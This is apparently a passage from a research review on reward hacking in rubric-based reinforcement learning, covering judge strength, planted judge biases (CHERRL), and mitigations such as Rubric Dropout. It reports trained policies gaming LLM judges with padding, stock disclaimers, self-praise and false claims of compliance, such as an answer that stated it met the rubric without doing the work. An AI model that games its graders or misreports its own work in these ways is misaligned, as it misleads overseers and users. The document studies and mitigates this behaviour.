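Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. All the rubrics came from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping every other setting the same. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three-model reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

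Every 25 steps, the researchers tested each policy on a fixed set of 300 questions and calculated an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

E = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

The sums run over every criterion for all 300 questions, and wₖ is a criterion's weight. Nₖ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier. Jₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 130 points' worth, the exploitation rate is 65%. Criteria that split the panel don't count as exploited, so the estimate is conservative.

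With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A larger policy made little difference. When Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

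The rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more than before, when real improvements become rare and the judge's errors continue as usual. This probably explains some of the rise here, because the reference score under the weak judge stopped improving around the middle of training. In medicine, the score went from 0.25 to 0.38 at step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it went from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35.

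By the panel's reading of the rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge did not improve in the second half of training, but it still ended better than it started. Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to detect that answers were getting worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing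 within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from all four runs by type of error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

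This analysis can't show whether the errors clustered on shared criteria, because the model that described each error was told to leave out all subject matter. Undeserved credit for a stock caveat therefore looks the same as undeserved credit for a half-finished explanation of blood chemistry. The weak-judge results are evidence about judges, since the rubrics were the same in both runs and a better judge removed most of the problem.

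### A strong judge and a lower-quality answer

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the final answers of a medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Among the questions where both comparisons produced a winner, the panel switched from the trained policy to the untrained model about 70% of the time when it didn't have the rubric.

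The same three models made both comparisons, so the rubrics probably caused the reversal. The policy really had learned to meet more of the criteria, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
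| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. That alone explains the conciseness score, and it may explain much of the factual one. The scale for factual correctness counts errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four errors earn a 3. An answer with three times as many claims and the same proportion of false ones will therefore get a lower rating. The researchers' own analysis fits this. As the policy met more presence-based criteria on a question, its answers made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely moved. (A patient reading the longer answer still comes across more false statements.)

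The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which listed the five qualities in the table and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rule is sensible, but it comes close to describing the two sets of answers being compared, so it probably widened the gap. The human experts whose labels the researchers used had graded single criteria, not whole answers, so nobody has confirmed that doctors or patients would share the panel's preference.

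The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench questions. The same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24, and where both comparisons produced a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. The policy's answers to those questions grew less, to about 3,400 characters.

Comparing the four runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from the judge. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. (The 0.95 and the 1.02 in the table are two measurements of the same run.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Switching to the stronger judge avoided about 1.3 points of decline in each subject. The remaining decline was substantial in medicine and small in science. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

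### Which criteria the policy learned to meet

If policies favor features that many rubrics reward, scores should rise most on the criteria that are easiest to reuse. Mahmoud and colleagues classify criteria by what the judge has to check and report the point-weighted rate at which the strong-judge medical policy met each type.

| What the judge checks | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
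|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | 45.4% | 56.2% |
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | 40.1% | 48.7% |
| Lists several items | 28.0% | 46.1% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| Makes a specific statement | 21.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% | 41.2% |
| Meets a style requirement | 54.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Is correct | 36.2% | 39.1% | 68.5% | 73.2% |
| Avoids a stated fault | 59.4% | 53.0% | 73.9% | 69.4% |

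On RubricHub, scores for safety disclaimers rose by about 35 points, far more than for anything else, while scores for specific statements rose by 13. We would expect this from the argument about shared criteria, because disclaimers are easier to reuse than specific statements. The panel's safety rating fell slightly over the same period, which suggests that the extra disclaimers did little to make the answers safer.

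The rest of the table fits less well. Style criteria are also easy to reuse, but they improved by only six points, perhaps because the policy already met more than half of them. On HealthBench, disclaimers gained about as much as lists. Disclaimers are both easy to write and widely requested, so the table can't separate these two explanations for their gain. To do that, the researchers would have to count how often each criterion recurs and check whether common ones improved faster than rare ones of equal difficulty.

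### Planting a preference in the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a direct test, although its subject is biased judges. The researchers built an environment called CHERRL, in which they know exactly what the judge wrongly rewards because they put it there. One judge grades an answer against its rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it. The reward is

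R = J + 0.5b

where J is the ordinary rubric score. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B.

The same bonus is available on every prompt, so the researchers in effect added one shared criterion to every rubric, with half the combined weight of the rest. The shared part makes up at least a third of the total reward (0.5 out of 1.5), compared with about a fifth for safety and style criteria in RubricHub.

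The researchers tested four features: particular words, a fixed three-part format, a tone of blessing or reassurance, and praise of the answer itself. They planted each one separately in training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the feature and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score leveled off or fell. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, automated tools that later examined the logs reported answers stuffed with "empower".

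The other two runs, with tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no such change. The researchers suspect that the policy almost never produced those features in those settings, so training had nothing to reinforce.

When the policy did pick up a feature, the timing varied widely. The researchers date the onset from the step when both the bonus has opened a clear gap between the total reward and the rubric score and the feature is common among top-scoring answers. They compare the onset with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, defined as the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

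| Planted feature | Training data | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies adopted features sooner when those features accompanied good answers, probably because the ordinary rubric score was already reinforcing them before the bonus made much difference. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from six runs. The onset for format is also uncertain, ranging from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. The pattern is worrying for real rubrics because headings and summaries often appear in good answers, so a policy should discover them early.

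How fast a feature spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone and self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the format 66% of the time. Format was also the only feature that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The researchers attribute this to difficulty. GRPO's scaling of rewards may also contribute, since it can cancel out the effect of a bonus's size.

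The policies trained with planted features also scored worse on outside tests than the policy trained without them. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the policy trained without a planted feature scored 33.3. The policies trained with planted words or format scored 27.3, and the one trained with self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and ordinary training raised that to 47.4. The policies trained with planted words and tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of that gain, and the self-praise policy scored 36.1, below the untrained model.

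Self-praise was the slowest feature to appear and did the most harm on both tests. Its low odds ratio may explain both results, because self-praise tends to come with poor answers. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the VerInstruct self-praise policy outscored the ordinarily trained policy, 10.5 to 8.5, so a test with a model as judge can evidently miss the problem or even reward it.

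CHERRL shows that a policy can learn a feature when every prompt rewards it, and that its answers can get worse. It doesn't show that repeating the bonus across prompts caused the decline, because no run applied the bonus to only some prompts or rewarded a different word on each one. A bonus this large might have done as much harm if it had varied from prompt to prompt.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

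Self-praise also appears when no one has deliberately introduced it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared two ways to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. They trained small models on 28,918 science questions, with RubricHub rubrics and Qwen3-32B as the judge. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitates finished answers from a larger model that was shown the rubric and told to maximize the score. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both methods are followed by reinforcement learning with the same rubrics and judge.

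One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy that began with fine-tuning described a derivation without giving it, claimed that its answer was "at least 7000 words long", and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. The policy that began with distillation wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues used keywords and phrases to search for this kind of shortcut, looking for mentions of the rubric and for statements about an answer's own correctness, structure, length or compliance with numerical requirements. At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of answers from the policy that began with fine-tuning and 1.7% from the other. In a separate run with no explicit instruction to maximize the score, the larger model used a different shortcut, producing outlines that earned credit without the content they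 listed.

A keyword search can flag innocent sentences, so the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with a new instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score of the policy that began with fine-tuning dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy's average dropped only from 0.894 to 0.889, but just 1.7% of its answers were regraded. Flagged answers lost roughly 0.57 and 0.29 points each, respectively. The new instruction therefore lowered the scores of flagged answers from both policies considerably, and the policies differed mainly in how many such answers they produced.

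The rubrics and the judge were the same in both runs, so they can't by themselves explain why one policy learned to claim that its answers complied and the other hardly did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers already contained some of these claims, that the policy copied them during fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. That would fit the CHERRL runs in which a bonus had no effect on a feature the policy rarely produced.

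*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports similar behavior on instructions that a program can check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under four reward systems. Two of them, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, write a rubric for each instruction, then read the answers and compare them side by side. The other two are versions of the researchers' own system, ReVeR, which grades each answer separately and can run code to count words or letters.

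They then counted claims of compliance on two sets of instructions, IFEval and MulDimIF. The last column gives the share of capitalization constraints that each policy failed.

| Policy | IFEval: ends with a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | IFEval: claims compliance (of 541) | MulDimIF: claims compliance (of 1,200) | MulDimIF: capitalization failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
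| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| ReVeR, fine-tuned | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, with further training | 23 | 2 | 25 | 4% |

The Rubric-ARM policy often said that it had followed instructions, and it also frequently broke them. The published counts don't show whether the answers that claimed compliance were the ones that failed, but the claims may have caused some of the failures. For example, if a user asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, a closing sentence that claims compliance breaks the rule if it begins with a capital letter.

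Under IFEval's strict scoring, the Rubric-ARM policy followed all the instructions in 63.4% of prompts, compared with 72.1% for the untrained model. A looser version of the test also checks each answer with its first line, last line, and bold or italic marks removed. The policy scored 75.4% on that version, slightly above the untrained model's 74.5%. The body of its answers followed instructions about as well as before, and the lower strict score came from the opening lines, closing lines or formatting that the policy added.

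On Arena-Hard, the same policy's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared when the scoring adjusted for style. A judge that only reads responses can mistake presentation for quality, as happened with the CHERRL policy that praised itself. But reading alone doesn't fully explain the problem, because Rubric-RM also relies on reading and its policy claimed compliance only once on IFEval.

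A sentence claiming that an answer meets all requirements could earn credit under rubrics that share no criteria, if the same judge grades every answer and accepts such claims without checking them. A habit that appears in every answer is therefore poor evidence that the rubrics were alike.

### Who wrote the rubrics

None of these studies compares a policy trained on one author's rubrics with a policy trained on many authors' rubrics while keeping the questions and judge fixed. The comparisons they do make change other things:

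| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak and strong judge | The training judge | Rubrics, questions, starting model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, with and without the rubric | The instructions for the panel | Panel members, answers |
| CHERRL | A bonus for one feature on every prompt | Rubrics, judge model, starting model |
| Wang and colleagues | The training before reinforcement learning | Rubrics, judge |
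| *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, across systems | The rubric writer, the judge and the form of the reward | Questions, starting model |

The two versions of ReVeR come closest to the missing comparison, because they share a judge and differ only in the model that writes the rubrics. The second rubric writer is the first one after further training, which rewarded rubrics that led the judge to pick the answer people preferred. This training made the rubrics more generic. On instruction-following prompts, they dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added broad qualities such as accuracy. The policy trained with the second writer's rubrics averaged 57.4 across the tests, compared with 56.6 for the first policy, and its IFEval answers contained no more claims of compliance than the first policy's. We would expect it to have done worse if generic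 criteria invite exploitation.

That is mild evidence against a simple link between generic rubrics and harm. It comes from one training run per version, and a judge that can run code may have blocked the exploits that generic criteria would otherwise allow. Both policies also trained on rubrics from a single writer, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a mixture of writers would have had.

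The studies overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. Mahmoud and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues (in their experiments on dropping criteria at random) all trained on RubricHub rubrics. If RubricHub's design rules or merging step cause some of the problems, all three studies would be affected. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, was also the training judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Every policy in these runs started from a fairly small open model, mostly from the Qwen family.

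CHERRL could supply part of the missing evidence with little work. With the same bonus and judge, one run would reward the same word on every prompt, and another would reward a different word on each. If the first policy's answers deteriorated more, the difference would be due to repetition. Testing the effect of shared authorship would take more work, because rubrics from one author and from many would have to match in accuracy, length and the share of presence-based criteria before a difference between the policies could be attributed to who wrote them.

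## What happens when criteria are dropped at random

Yang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to templates repeated across prompts and partly to rubrics that never change during training, which give the policy a stable target. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, omits a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The name comes from dropout, an older technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

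### The runs without dropout

The researchers first trained policies in the ordinary way to see how they would go wrong, using GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The rubrics came from RubricHub and averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward.

Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training set. The medical test was the 1,000 hardest HealthBench cases. The science test was 368 ResearchQA questions that call for explanations of research topics. Each test has its own rubrics.

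The largest medical policy's scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when its reference score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. The largest science policy's reference score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini was awarding these two policies 95 to 98% of the available points on the training questions.

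Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. In science, every late answer ran to the length limit. These answers are consistent with a policy that had learned a few structural habits and applied them everywhere. But the judge here was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the weak judge in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, so the same rubrics might have done less damage with a better judge.

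### How the method works

For each prompt, the method draws a mask, a list of values mₖ that are 1 for the criteria that count at this step and 0 for the others. The reward becomes

R̃ = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

The trainer chooses one number, f, the fraction of criteria to drop. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

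All the answers in a rollout group share one mask, because separate masks would make their scores impossible to compare. Answer A from the sodium bicarbonate example gives the right dose but isn't well organized. It scores 5/11, or 0.45, if the mask drops the dose criterion, and 10/14, or 0.71, if it drops the organization criterion. With separate masks, two identical copies of A could get very different advantages. A shared mask also gives every answer the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

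Yang and colleagues work out what dropout does to an answer's lead over its group before that division. Let δₖ be the answer's mark on criterion k minus the group's average mark, so that the lead with the full rubric is u = Σ wₖδₖ. If each criterion survives independently with probability 1 − f, the lead ũ under dropout has

E[ũ] = (1 − f)u

Var[ũ] = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

The first line means dropout shrinks every criterion's average contribution by the same factor. The second means it adds more noise to some leads than to others. At f = 0.5, a six-point lead on one criterion has a variance of 9, while a lead of one point on each of six criteria has a variance of 1.5. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that depends on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established result.

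Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping criteria at random can strengthen a trivial criterion as well as weaken one. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the mask drops one of the four criteria at random. Answer B, which is well organized but gives the wrong dose, then has an average advantage of +0.10, compared with −0.16 under the full rubric. The rise comes from the masks that drop the dose criterion and leave organization as the only difference between the answers. A rubric with 30 criteria will rarely produce such a stark case.

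### Dropping similar criteria together

Random dropping is less effective when several criteria state the same requirement. If r criteria do so and the method drops each with probability f, the requirement disappears with probability f^r. At f = 0.5, that is 25% for two copies and 12.5% for three. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria in advance and keeps or drops each group as a unit. The requirement then disappears with probability f, however many times the rubric states it.

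An embedding model compares the text of the criteria within each rubric to group them into blocks. Two criteria go in the same block if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts, is at least 0.62. Chains of similar criteria can produce large blocks, so the method breaks up any block larger than three criteria or 40% of the rubric, whichever is greater.

The 16 criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric form five blocks. One block contains the criteria for two explanations of why the injury becomes less likely with age, the numbered list of anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Dropping this block removes credit for both the phrase and the explanations, as intended. But the blocks are grouped by subject, so the criteria about presentation are spread across them. The numbered list is in one block, the section titled "Upper Age Limit" is in another, and the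 requirement to use two medical names twice is in a third. A policy that generally adds lists and headings would still earn some credit for them under most masks.

The researchers replayed masks on saved answers to eight science questions to measure how much reward remains when near-copies of the dropped criteria are still present. Dropping half the criteria individually removed only about 20% of the variation in reward within a group, because the remaining criteria tended to favor the same answers. The researchers estimate that dropping criteria in blocks would remove about 30%. This estimate is rough, because the same formula gives only about 12% for individual criteria, compared with the measured 20%.

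### How much dropout helped

The table gives average reference scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent. The last column gives the difference in points between dropping blocks and dropping single criteria, both at about 50%.

| Test and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Blocks minus single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
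| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Dropout never lowered the average, and it raised the average at every size in science. The best rate varied without an obvious pattern. In a wider sweep on the largest medical policy, every rate from 20% to 50% beat no dropout, while 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

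Nearly every figure here comes from one training run each, except those for the medical policy with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained twice with each kind of dropout. The first run with half the single criteria dropped scored 26.2, and the second scored 23.1, marginally below the run without dropout. The three-point gain in the table, the largest in medicine, therefore comes from the better of two runs. The advantage of dropping blocks at that size also depends on which runs are compared. It appears in the second run of each kind, but in the first runs, dropping single criteria scored 1.1 points higher. Averaged over both pairs, dropping blocks scores a little under a point higher.

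The gains of six or seven points for the largest science policy are harder to attribute to chance, although nobody has measured how much the science runs vary. Even so, dropout only made the collapse smaller. With half the criteria dropped, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The difference persisted when the researchers continued both runs to two passes through the data.

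Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. In medicine, the largest policy's best score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. A trainer who can run a stronger judge every 20 steps could do about as well without dropout by stopping at the peak. Dropout is more useful when the trainer can't tell that the peak has passed.

Another group, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), also reports gains from dropout in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Dropping 30% or 50% of the criteria beat ordinary training on all four of their tests, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. This makes it more likely that dropout really helps, at least for Qwen3 policies trained on RubricHub.

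### Which answers improved

At step 600, the largest policies met nearly the same share of test criteria by GPT-4o-mini's grading whether or not they had trained with dropout, about 87% in medicine and 88 to 90% in science. Under the stronger judge, the share was higher for policies trained with half the criteria dropped, at 52.3% versus 48.7% in medicine and 53.4% versus 46.0% in science.

In science, the biggest gains were on criteria that require analysis. The pass rate for comparisons rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, and for limitations from 52.4% to 64.8%, while the pass rate for criteria that require an example rose only about four points. In medicine, the pass rate for context awareness, which covers whether an answer responds to the patient's situation, rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the pass rate for communication barely changed.

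This fits the idea that dropout keeps easy habits from displacing difficult content, but the results for smaller policies fit it less well. The 4-billion-parameter science policy trained with half the criteria dropped did slightly worse on comparisons than the one trained without dropout. With 30% of criteria dropped, the medical policy lost seven points on context awareness.

The answers also stayed more varied. Yang and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In science, the largest policy's average entropy late in training was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with single criteria dropped and 0.356 with blocks of criteria dropped. The order was the same in medicine, but the differences were smaller.

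### Reweighting criteria instead

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite of dropout. Its method, POW3R, raises the weight of criteria on which a group's answers differ and lowers the weight of criteria that all the answers meet or all miss. Each weight stays between 0.67 and 1.5 times its original value.

Their reason is efficiency. When they sampled answers from two models without rubric training, roughly half of the criteria didn't distinguish between the answers in a group. Those criteria made up 45 to 51% of the weight and gave the policy no training signal.

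Yang and colleagues trained their largest medical policy with POW3R, and its late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. It also had the highest overclaim rate of any medical run at that size, at 42.2%. Its best checkpoint matched those of the other runs, so it fell behind only after its peak. The researchers suggest that POW3R concentrates reward on whatever the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible for a half-learned habit. Some answers in a group have the habit and others don't, so POW3R gives extra weight to the criterion that rewards it just as the habit is spreading.

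Tyagi and colleagues had found the reverse. In their tests on three models, with three runs averaged for each, POW3R beat fixed weights by 1.6 to 3.1 points on HealthBench. Tyagi is also an author of the dropout paper. The two papers used different versions of POW3R, however. The original gives each category of criteria, such as accuracy or communication, equal weight, which Yang and colleagues could not do because RubricHub has no category labels. Balancing the categories alone accounted for 0.8 to 1.7 points of the original gains. Yang and colleagues also recalculated the weights from scratch at each step, whereas the original adjusts them gradually.

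The tests also differed. Tyagi and colleagues trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and tested on other HealthBench cases. Both of their judges came from the GPT-5.4 family, so a policy that exploited weaknesses common to that family could have scored higher than it deserved. The opposing result comes from one run of a modified method. Neither result bears directly on shared criteria, because POW3R treats a criterion the same whether or not it recurs in other rubrics.

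### Does the result implicate shared templates?

Yang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that a shortcut earns reward only on the steps where its criterion survives, so training never reliably reinforces it. This explanation holds for a criterion found in one rubric but not for one that a template repeats across many, because the method draws a separate mask for every prompt and can drop the criterion for some while keeping it for others.

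The science set has 29,418 prompts, and 600 steps cover it about 1.3 times, which implies around 64 prompts per step. If all 64 rubrics included a criterion for clear organization, randomly dropping half the criteria would leave it in about 32 of them, and the number would almost always fall between 20 and 44. Clearly organized responses would therefore still earn credit for it at every step.

A shared habit would also keep its share of the reward, because dropout shrinks the shared and prompt-specific parts of the reward by the same factor on average, at least before GRPO standardizes the scores. The added noise would have little effect on a shared habit, since noise that is independent across prompts mostly averages out over dozens of prompts. It doesn't average out this way for a shortcut that works on only one prompt. If dropout works by adding noise, it should therefore slow prompt-specific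 shortcuts more than shared ones.

Redrawing the masks also can't explain why the scores began to separate soon after their peaks at steps 200 to 240. The first pass through the data ended around step 460, and during that pass each prompt comes up once, with one mask. Training until then is no different from using rubrics permanently cut in half. A run with permanently shortened rubrics would show whether redrawing the masks matters at all.

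Block Dropout looks for similar criteria only within each rubric, so it doesn't fill the gap. If 500 rubrics contain the same sentence about clear language, it will drop the sentence from some and keep it in the rest.

Some evidence still supports the researchers. Answers from the ordinary runs collapsed into a common template, and answers from the dropout runs did so less. Dropout must have weakened general habits somehow, even if the proposed explanation is wrong. A habit such as adding headings may earn credit from several criteria in the same rubric, which would make it behave partly like a prompt-specific shortcut after all.

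An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to removing shared criteria, but it didn't help. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on RubricHub's medical rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which they kept out of training. Ordinary training cut the score from 54.1 to 26.0. In a second version, they gave no weight to formatting criteria (7.2% of the total) or duplicates (11.3%), tripled the weight of critical ones and penalized recommendations for needless tests. This version averaged 25.3 over three runs. The result is hard to interpret because several things changed at once, and if "duplicates" means repeats within a rubric, many shared criteria stayed in. Still, it counts against the idea that formatting criteria cause most of the harm.

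Conciseness is another case that frequency does not explain well. Xia, Xu and Shi found that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily in chat training while the total rubric score rose. The policy gained more reward by adding material than it lost by being long-winded. If frequency were what mattered, the policy should have learned to be concise early, because that demand would suit almost any prompt. A shared criterion apparently has to be easy to satisfy and compatible with the rest of the rubric before a policy will learn it everywhere.

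Dropout does not change the rubrics themselves, whatever its effect on the policy. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point and proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts.

### An experiment that removes only shared criteria

A direct test would delete the shared criteria and change nothing else. Finding them requires comparing criteria across the whole training set. An embedding model could find near-copies. A second model could label features that differently worded criteria reward, such as headings or a closing caveat, and people could check a sample of the labels. A criterion might count as shared if the same requirement appears in at least 1% of the rubrics.

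Four sets of rubrics would then cover the main explanations:

| Rubrics used in training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | How far answers decline in ordinary training |
| Shared criteria deleted | Whether the decline shrinks without them |
| The same weight of prompt-specific criteria deleted | Whether any shorter rubric would have helped as much |
| Shared criteria rewritten so that only content particular to the prompt can meet them | Whether the reusable wording caused the harm or the demand itself did |

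The third set needs care because shared criteria are often easier than specific ones, so deleting them also removes easy points. The prompt-specific criteria chosen for deletion should therefore be ones that the untrained policy meets as often as the shared criteria, and that the training judge wrongly credits as often. If deleting the shared criteria improves answers more than deleting the matched ones, repetition across prompts is the likely reason. If both deletions help equally, the cause is more likely to be easy criteria, or long rubrics in general.

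The questions, judge, starting model and number of steps would stay the same throughout. The researchers should count headings, caveats and similar habits in the answers. They should also have people or strong models compare answers without a rubric, because a test rubric could reward the same habits as the training rubrics.

One run per condition wouldn't be enough. Repeated runs by Yang and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between identical runs, though this estimate comes from only two pairs. With that much variation, each condition would need about five runs for a two-point difference to be twice its standard error. The experiment would take 20 runs in all, using small models and existing rubrics.

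A variant of dropout could test the explanation for its effect. Ordinary dropout removes a shared criterion from about half the rubrics at each step. The variant would remove it from all the rubrics on half the steps and from none on the other half. Each criterion would count just as often as before, but a habit such as adding headings would earn no reward on half the steps. If unreliable reinforcement is what stops a policy from learning a template, the variant should work better than ordinary dropout.

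## Whether the learned habits carry over to new authors and graders

A policy can raise its rubric score by learning a skill, such as keeping track of many instructions at once, or by learning what a particular group of authors and a particular judge tend to reward. The usual check is to test the policy on tasks set aside before training, but Surge AI acknowledges that those tasks share the training data's authors, templates and judge. A policy that had learned only to satisfy the shared criteria would therefore score higher on them too. Surge AI wrote in an earlier post about agents that a policy can also exploit quirks of its tools or grading code, so the company also tests its trained models on outside benchmarks.

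### Surge's instruction-following data

ComplexConstraints is Surge's set of 1,000 training prompts for tasks such as business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria each. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of them, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and tested it on the rest. The share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

Shared criteria could explain the whole gain only if they made up a large share of the rubric weight. That share would need to be 37% if the policy met 57.9% of the shared criteria before training and all of them afterward, or 19% if it met 20% of them before training. Outsiders could estimate the actual share by counting repeated criteria in a benchmark that Surge has published, which has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria from the same authoring process.

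Some requirements would be hard to meet by habit. One staff-scheduling instruction forbids assigning anyone with a religious dietary restriction to pork preparation, so the policy has to work out which employees that rules out.

The trained model also improved on two outside benchmarks. On AdvancedIF, the share of tasks it passed rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, a gain of 8.4 points. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, it rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, a gain of 10.1 points. Comparing these gains with the 15.5 points on Surge's own tasks doesn't show how much failed to transfer, because the 15.5 points refer to single criteria and the other two figures to whole tasks. For example, if a model improves from 90% to 95% on each of ten independent criteria, the share of tasks on which it meets all ten rises from 35% to 60%.

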